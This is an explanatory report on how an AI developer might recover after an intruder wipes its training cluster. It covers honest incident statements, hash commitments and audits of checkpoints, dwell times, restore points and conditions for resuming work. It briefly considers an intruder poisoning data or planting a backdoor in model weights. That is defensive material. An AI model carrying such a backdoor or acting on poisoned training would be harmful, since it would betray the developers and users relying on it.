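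F5 worded its statement carefully, but other organizations repeated it in stronger terms. *F5 Security Incident*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, stays close to the original, saying that the reviews "confirm there is no evidence" of tampering. *Inside the F5 Breach*, from the security company Rapid7, reports that both reviewers "confirmed no tampering" had occurred. An alert from NHS Digital (2025), part of England's health service, went furthest, telling hospitals that the attacker "has not, and cannot," modify the code in F5's releases. A review of past changes can't show what an attacker is able to do, so "cannot" goes well beyond F5's statement.

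TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack* reports that F5 said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed or modified the source code of NGINX, its web-server software. For BIG-IP, F5 could deny only modification, because it knew the intruder had accessed that code.

The hypothetical developer could say, with similar precision, that the day-39 checkpoint matches a hash that an outside service received on day 39, and that it has not yet established whether the checkpoints from day 40 to day 60 are sound. Putting the finding and its limit in one sentence makes it harder to repeat the finding alone.

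The developer will probably have to correct some of its early statements. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and its description of the five datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* suggests labelling each point as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, and argues that a dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew at each stage. The labels also let the developer respond truthfully to a new claim on day 62, when it may only be able to label most of its files "unknown".

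### Hashes committed before an incident

A later check at RubyGems shows the value of recording hashes early. In 2016 the site fixed a flaw that could have let someone replace a gem. RubyGems' *Gem replacement vulnerability and mitigation* (2016) explains that the site had recorded a SHA-256 hash of each gem on upload since 8 February 2015, so it could fully verify gems uploaded after that date. For older gems, it could show only that nobody had changed them since then. The team also found more than 750 gems with several stored versions of the same file, and compared the files' dates with those in its database.

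RubyGems kept those hashes itself, so users had to trust its records. After the 2013 attack, Vajjala (2013) proposed automatically copying gems and their hashes to other servers. Users can now keep their own records. Version 2.6 of Bundler, a tool that installs gems, can store each gem's hash in a project's lock file and check it before installation, according to the programming blog mensfeld.pl. If someone later replaces a gem, the new file won't match the hashes stored on thousands of users' computers.

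An AI developer can give outsiders a similar record without giving them the weights. It can publish the Merkle root of each day's checkpoint, or place the root in escrow with an outside organization that keeps it until someone needs it. However, a published root could help criminals sell stolen weights, because buyers could use it to confirm that the weights were genuine.

The developer can avoid this by publishing a commitment instead. It chooses a long random number, *r*, joins it to the root, *h*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

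*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *h*)

The symbol ‖ means one value follows the other. Nobody can work out *h* from *c*, and the developer cannot later find a different *r* and *h* that give the same *c*. The developer has to keep *r* where the intruder cannot delete it, because the commitment is useless without it.

Suppose the intruder claims to have replaced the day-39 checkpoint while it was in storage, and the developer had published a commitment on day 39. An outside auditor could check the claim as follows:

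1. The auditor takes their own hashing program to an isolated machine on the developer's premises, where staff have attached a read-only copy of the restored checkpoint.
2. The program calculates the root, which takes about two hours.
3. The developer gives the auditor *r*. The auditor joins it to the root, hashes the result and compares it with the published *c*.
4. The auditor tells the public whether they match, and leaves without a copy of the weights.

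The auditor has to calculate the root from the restored file. If the developer only announced *r* and *h*, this would show only that it had kept its old records, because it could give the correct root even if the checkpoint had changed or no longer existed.

An auditor could also prepare a remote test. On day 39, their program picks several secret numbers and, for each one, hashes the number followed by the whole checkpoint. The auditor keeps the numbers and the hashes, but not the weights. After the restore, they reveal one number and ask the developer for the matching hash. The developer can calculate it only if it has an identical checkpoint. Each number can be used only once, because the developer could store the hash and reuse it. The test shows that the developer has the right file, but not that the resumed run will use it.

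Neither method can settle a claim that the intruder altered the weights in memory on day 45, because the developer would have committed to the altered checkpoint. To let outsiders investigate that claim, the developer would also need to commit to the day's code, data order, settings and random seed. If training is deterministic, the auditor could then watch staff rerun day 45 and compare the new root with the committed one.

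## Which copy should be restored, and when can work resume?

The developer has to choose a restore point, the past moment to which it returns a file or system. An older copy is more likely to predate the intrusion, but restoring it discards more work. In the hypothetical run, the developer loses 21 days of training by returning to day 39, but only the few hours before the wipe by returning to day 60.

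### How long intruders stay before anyone notices

Dwell time depends heavily on what the intruder wants. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the company's 2025 investigations, gives a median of 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Ransomware gangs are much faster because they get paid only after the victim knows about the attack. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a median of 5 days for 2024 cases in which the attackers themselves alerted the victim, most notably with ransomware.

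Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days across 661 cases, but 84% of those cases came from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% came from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, so Mandiant's overall median mostly reflects other kinds of intrusion.

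| Cases | Period | Median dwell time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investigations | 2025 | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Espionage | 2025 | 122 days | Mandiant |
| Victim found the intruder | 2025 | 9 days | Help Net Security |
| Outsider told the victim | 2025 | 25 days | Help Net Security |
| Attacker told the victim | 2024 | 5 days | Kutscher |
| All cases | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 3 days | Sophos |
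| Incident response without ransomware | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 6 days | Sophos |

The DFIR Report's *Cats Got Your Files Lynx Ransomware* (2025) describes a fairly typical ransomware case. The intruder logged in with a stolen password, reached a domain controller within minutes and later paused. About 178 hours after the first login, the intruder had deleted the backup jobs and was deploying ransomware.

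### Why a median is a poor guide

About half of intrusions last longer than the median. If the hypothetical developer went back 14 days from the wipe, it would restore the day-47 checkpoint, which was saved a week after the intruder arrived. If the intruder was a spy who had stayed for 122 days, the break-in would have happened two months before training began, so no checkpoint from the run would predate it. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor often installed on network appliances, lasted even longer, averaging 393 days in Mandiant's cases.

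SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant's median time to detect an intrusion fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, but also that more intrusions in 2025 went unnoticed for one to six months.

Dwell times also depend on the earliest activity investigators could find. Mandiant warns that organizations often keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show how a long intrusion began. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. With seven days of logs, the hypothetical developer could see back only to day 54 and might wrongly conclude that the intruder arrived then.

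### Why the entry date moves earlier

Investigators usually start from the damage and work backwards, so new evidence tends to move the estimated entry date earlier. The date can move later if an early sign turns out to be unrelated, but missing logs make that hard to confirm.

SolarWinds revised the date of the earliest known intruder activity in its network from about eight months later to January 2019, according to CyberScoop's *SolarWinds CEO reveals much earlier hack timeline, regrets company blaming intern*. Mandiant traced a data theft campaign to intruders who had accessed the GitHub account of Salesloft, a sales-software company, between March and June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the intruders downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. An AI developer that discovered similar access would have to reconsider whether its training code can be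 trusted, as well as when the intruders got in.

Investigators sometimes cannot determine when an intrusion began. Hackers stole student records from the education company PowerSchool between 19 and 28 December 2024. SecurityWeek's *PowerSchool Portal Compromised Months Before Massive Data Breach* reports that someone had used the same stolen credentials between 16 August and 17 September. The security company CrowdStrike could not establish that it was the same intruder, and the logs did not go back far enough to show whether the earlier intruder had reached the student records. A developer in this position should treat the August date as the start of the intrusion when choosing a restore point, because it has no evidence that the earlier intruder did not change its files.

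Ransomware cases can have a similar problem, because one group often breaks in and passes its access to another. Mandiant found that attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of ransomware cases in 2025. The handover usually took seconds, but investigators should still look for the first group's entry as well as the second group's first action.

### Using different dates for different files

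The developer does not have to restore everything to the same date. Restoring older code adds little work, since staff can reapply the changes they have reviewed, but restoring older weights means spending a day of cluster time to repeat each lost day of training. The developer can therefore combine reviewed older code with later weights, if the weights match an outside record and staff have examined where they came from.

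A restored checkpoint's weights, optimizer state and step count should all come from the same save, and the tokenizer must be the one the model was trained with. Combining day-60 weights with Adam's averages from day 39 would apply old gradient information to a model that has since changed.

Older code may also fail to work with newer weights. Suppose an engineer split one of the model's layers into two on day 35. The day-39 checkpoint would have two tensors where the day-30 code is written to load one, so loading would stop with an error. Staff could fix this by reviewing and reapplying the day-35 change.

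A changed setting is more dangerous because it may not cause an error. If the team lowered the learning rate on day 36, training with the day-30 configuration would resume at the old, higher rate without an error. Staff should list every setting that changed between the two dates and approve each one for the resumed run.

Removing poisoned documents can also disrupt a resumed run. The checkpoint records a position in the dataset, and deleting a document before that position shifts every document that follows. If the random seed comes from a hash of the dataset, the whole order changes, so the resumed run would repeat some text and miss some. The simplest solution is to keep the old order and seed and give the software a list of documents to skip.

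Before resuming training on the whole cluster, staff can run a few hundred steps and compare the model's average error with the original logs. A sudden jump suggests that the code, settings and weights don't match. Normal error shows that they work together, but it doesn't rule out tampering with the weights.

### Day 39 or day 60?

The best choice for the hypothetical developer depends on what evidence survived. In each case below, investigators believe the intruder entered on day 40.

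| Evidence | Restore from | Training lost | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hash registry, and good evidence that the intruder never reached the training job | Day 60 | Less than a day | The logs may have missed some access |
| Outside hash registry, but the intruder could reach the job | Day 39 | 21 days | The intruder may have arrived before day 40 |
| No registry | Day 39, if it passes further checks | 21 days | Someone may have altered the stored file, or arrived earlier |

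An intruder can wipe a cluster without having controlled its training job for long. For example, they might spend 20 days on the office network before stealing a cluster administrator's password on day 61 of a training run. If logs stored elsewhere support this timeline, and the day-60 checkpoint matches the registry, the developer can reasonably keep all 60 days of training. The evidence must also cover the job's data, code and containers, because the intruder could have altered the run through any of them. It would be wise to keep the day-39 checkpoint, which predates the intrusion, in case investigators later find a compromised account they had missed.

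If the intruder could reach the training job, a matching hash is not enough to trust the day 60 checkpoint, and the developer should go back to day 39. Verifying the later checkpoints by repeating the 21 days of training would save no computation.

With no registry, both checkpoints are doubtful. Day 39 is still the better choice, partly because staff can test it by loading the day-38 checkpoint and repeating one day of training with clean code and data. If training is deterministic, the result should match the stored day-39 checkpoint bit for bit. An altered day-39 file would pass this test only if the intruder had also altered the day-38 file and trained from it for a day. That would have taken about as much computing power as the real run used in a day, and somebody would probably have noticed.

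This test is weaker if training is not deterministic, in which case an offline copy or a partner's copy would be better evidence. If the developer can't find such evidence, it can restart from day 1 and lose 60 days, or limit the day-39 model to isolated research.

### If the intruder arrived on day 30

Suppose investigators then find that the intruder entered on day 30. The day-60 checkpoint is still a reasonable choice in the first case, provided the logs also show that the intruder stayed out of the job from day 30 to day 39. If the surviving logs begin on day 35, the developer can't show this for days 30 to 34 and should treat the job as exposed.

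In the other two cases, the restore point moves to day 29 and the loss rises to 31 days. The day-39 checkpoint still matches the registry, but the cluster saved it nine days after the intruder got in. Without a registry, staff would now test the day-29 checkpoint by rerunning day 29 of training from the day-28 checkpoint.

The developer also has more code to review. It had planned to start from the day-30 code, ten days before the attacker was thought to have entered. To keep the same ten-day margin, it now has to start from the day-20 code and review about 2,000 commits instead of 1,500.

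If investigators think the compromise probably began on day 40 of a 100-day training run but cannot rule out day 30, restoring the checkpoint from day 29 instead of day 39 adds 10 days of training. But if the developer resumes from day 39 and discovers only after finishing the run that the checkpoint was bad, it has to repeat 71 days, from day 30 to day 100. Counting only training time, the older checkpoint is the better choice if the chance of this happening is above 10/71, or about 14%. A backdoor that nobody discovers could do much more harm than a delay, which is a reason to use the older checkpoint even at a lower probability.

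### Which old checkpoints to keep

These choices are available only if the developer has kept the older checkpoints. Keeping all 100 from the full run would take 1,400 TB, so a developer may want to keep only some of them. The table shows which checkpoints would remain under four retention rules when the intruder wipes the cluster on day 61, assuming the backups survive.

| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Restore point if entry was day 40 | Restore point if entry was day 30 |
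|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 840 TB | Day 39, 21 days lost | Day 29, 31 days lost |
| Last 14 days, and one a week before that | 280 TB | Day 35, 25 days lost | Day 28, 32 days lost |
| Last 14 days, and every tenth day before that | 252 TB | Day 30, 30 days lost | Day 20, 40 days lost |
| Last 14 days only | 196 TB | None, 60 days lost | None, 60 days lost |

Keeping only the last 14 days of checkpoints is a poor choice. They are enough to recover from most crashes, but if an intruder has had access for three weeks, they all date from after the break-in. Also keeping one checkpoint from each week takes 84 TB more storage and saves 35 days of training if the intruder entered on day 40. Leaving out the 16-bit weights would make each checkpoint 2 TB smaller.

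Thinning also removes the starting points that staff need to repeat individual days of training. The developer should at least keep the hash of every checkpoint it deletes. If training is deterministic, staff who restore the day-35 checkpoint can train for four more days and compare the new checkpoint's hash with the saved day-39 hash. A match would show that the rebuilt cluster is reproducing the original run.

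The retained copies also have to survive the attack. Help Net Security reports that in one of Mandiant's cases, attackers wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping backups in write-once storage, separate from the company's main account system.

### When work can resume

Published guidance covers restored computer systems better than restored models. Mandiant recommends cleaning and validating systems in an isolated environment before returning them to use, and NIST asks organizations to verify both their backups and what they restore. TechTarget advises assigning backup verification to a specific person or team. There appears to be no published standard for when a developer may resume training a model that an intruder could have altered. The conditions marked "inference" below are proposals based on how the attacks and checks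 work.

| Use | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Staff have examined the restored files in an isolated environment | Guidance: Mandiant |
| Internal research | The model has no credentials or internet access, and nobody uses its output to train other models or write production code | Inference |
| Further training | Staff have verified the backups and the rebuilt systems, and fixed the cause of the intrusion | Guidance: NIST |
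| Further training | The weights match an outside record or have passed the further checks, and staff have recorded why they trust their origin | Inference |
| Further training | Staff have reviewed changes to the code, data and settings, and a short trial run behaves normally | Inference |
| Public service | Staff have checked for leftover poisoning and confirmed normal performance | Draft guidance: NIST, written for AI used in cyber defence |
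| Public service | The model passes refusal tests, and the weights answering requests match the approved hash | Inference |
| Public service | An older, trusted model is ready to replace it | Inference |

To return to public service, a model must meet the conditions for further training and some additional ones. But a finished model from before the intrusion may be able to return to service while the half-trained one is still under investigation, especially if a customer or partner has a copy with a matching hash.

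The following suggestions about who should approve each use are also inferences. The head of the recovery team could approve isolated research, since a mistake there should affect only machines that staff can erase. The head of security and the head of the training run should both have to approve further training. A senior executive who is not responsible for the release date should approve serving the model to the public, after an outside reviewer has examined the evidence.

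Each approval should include the checkpoint's hash and the date investigators assumed the attacker got in. If they later move that date to before the checkpoint was saved, the approval should lapse until the same people have reviewed the evidence again.
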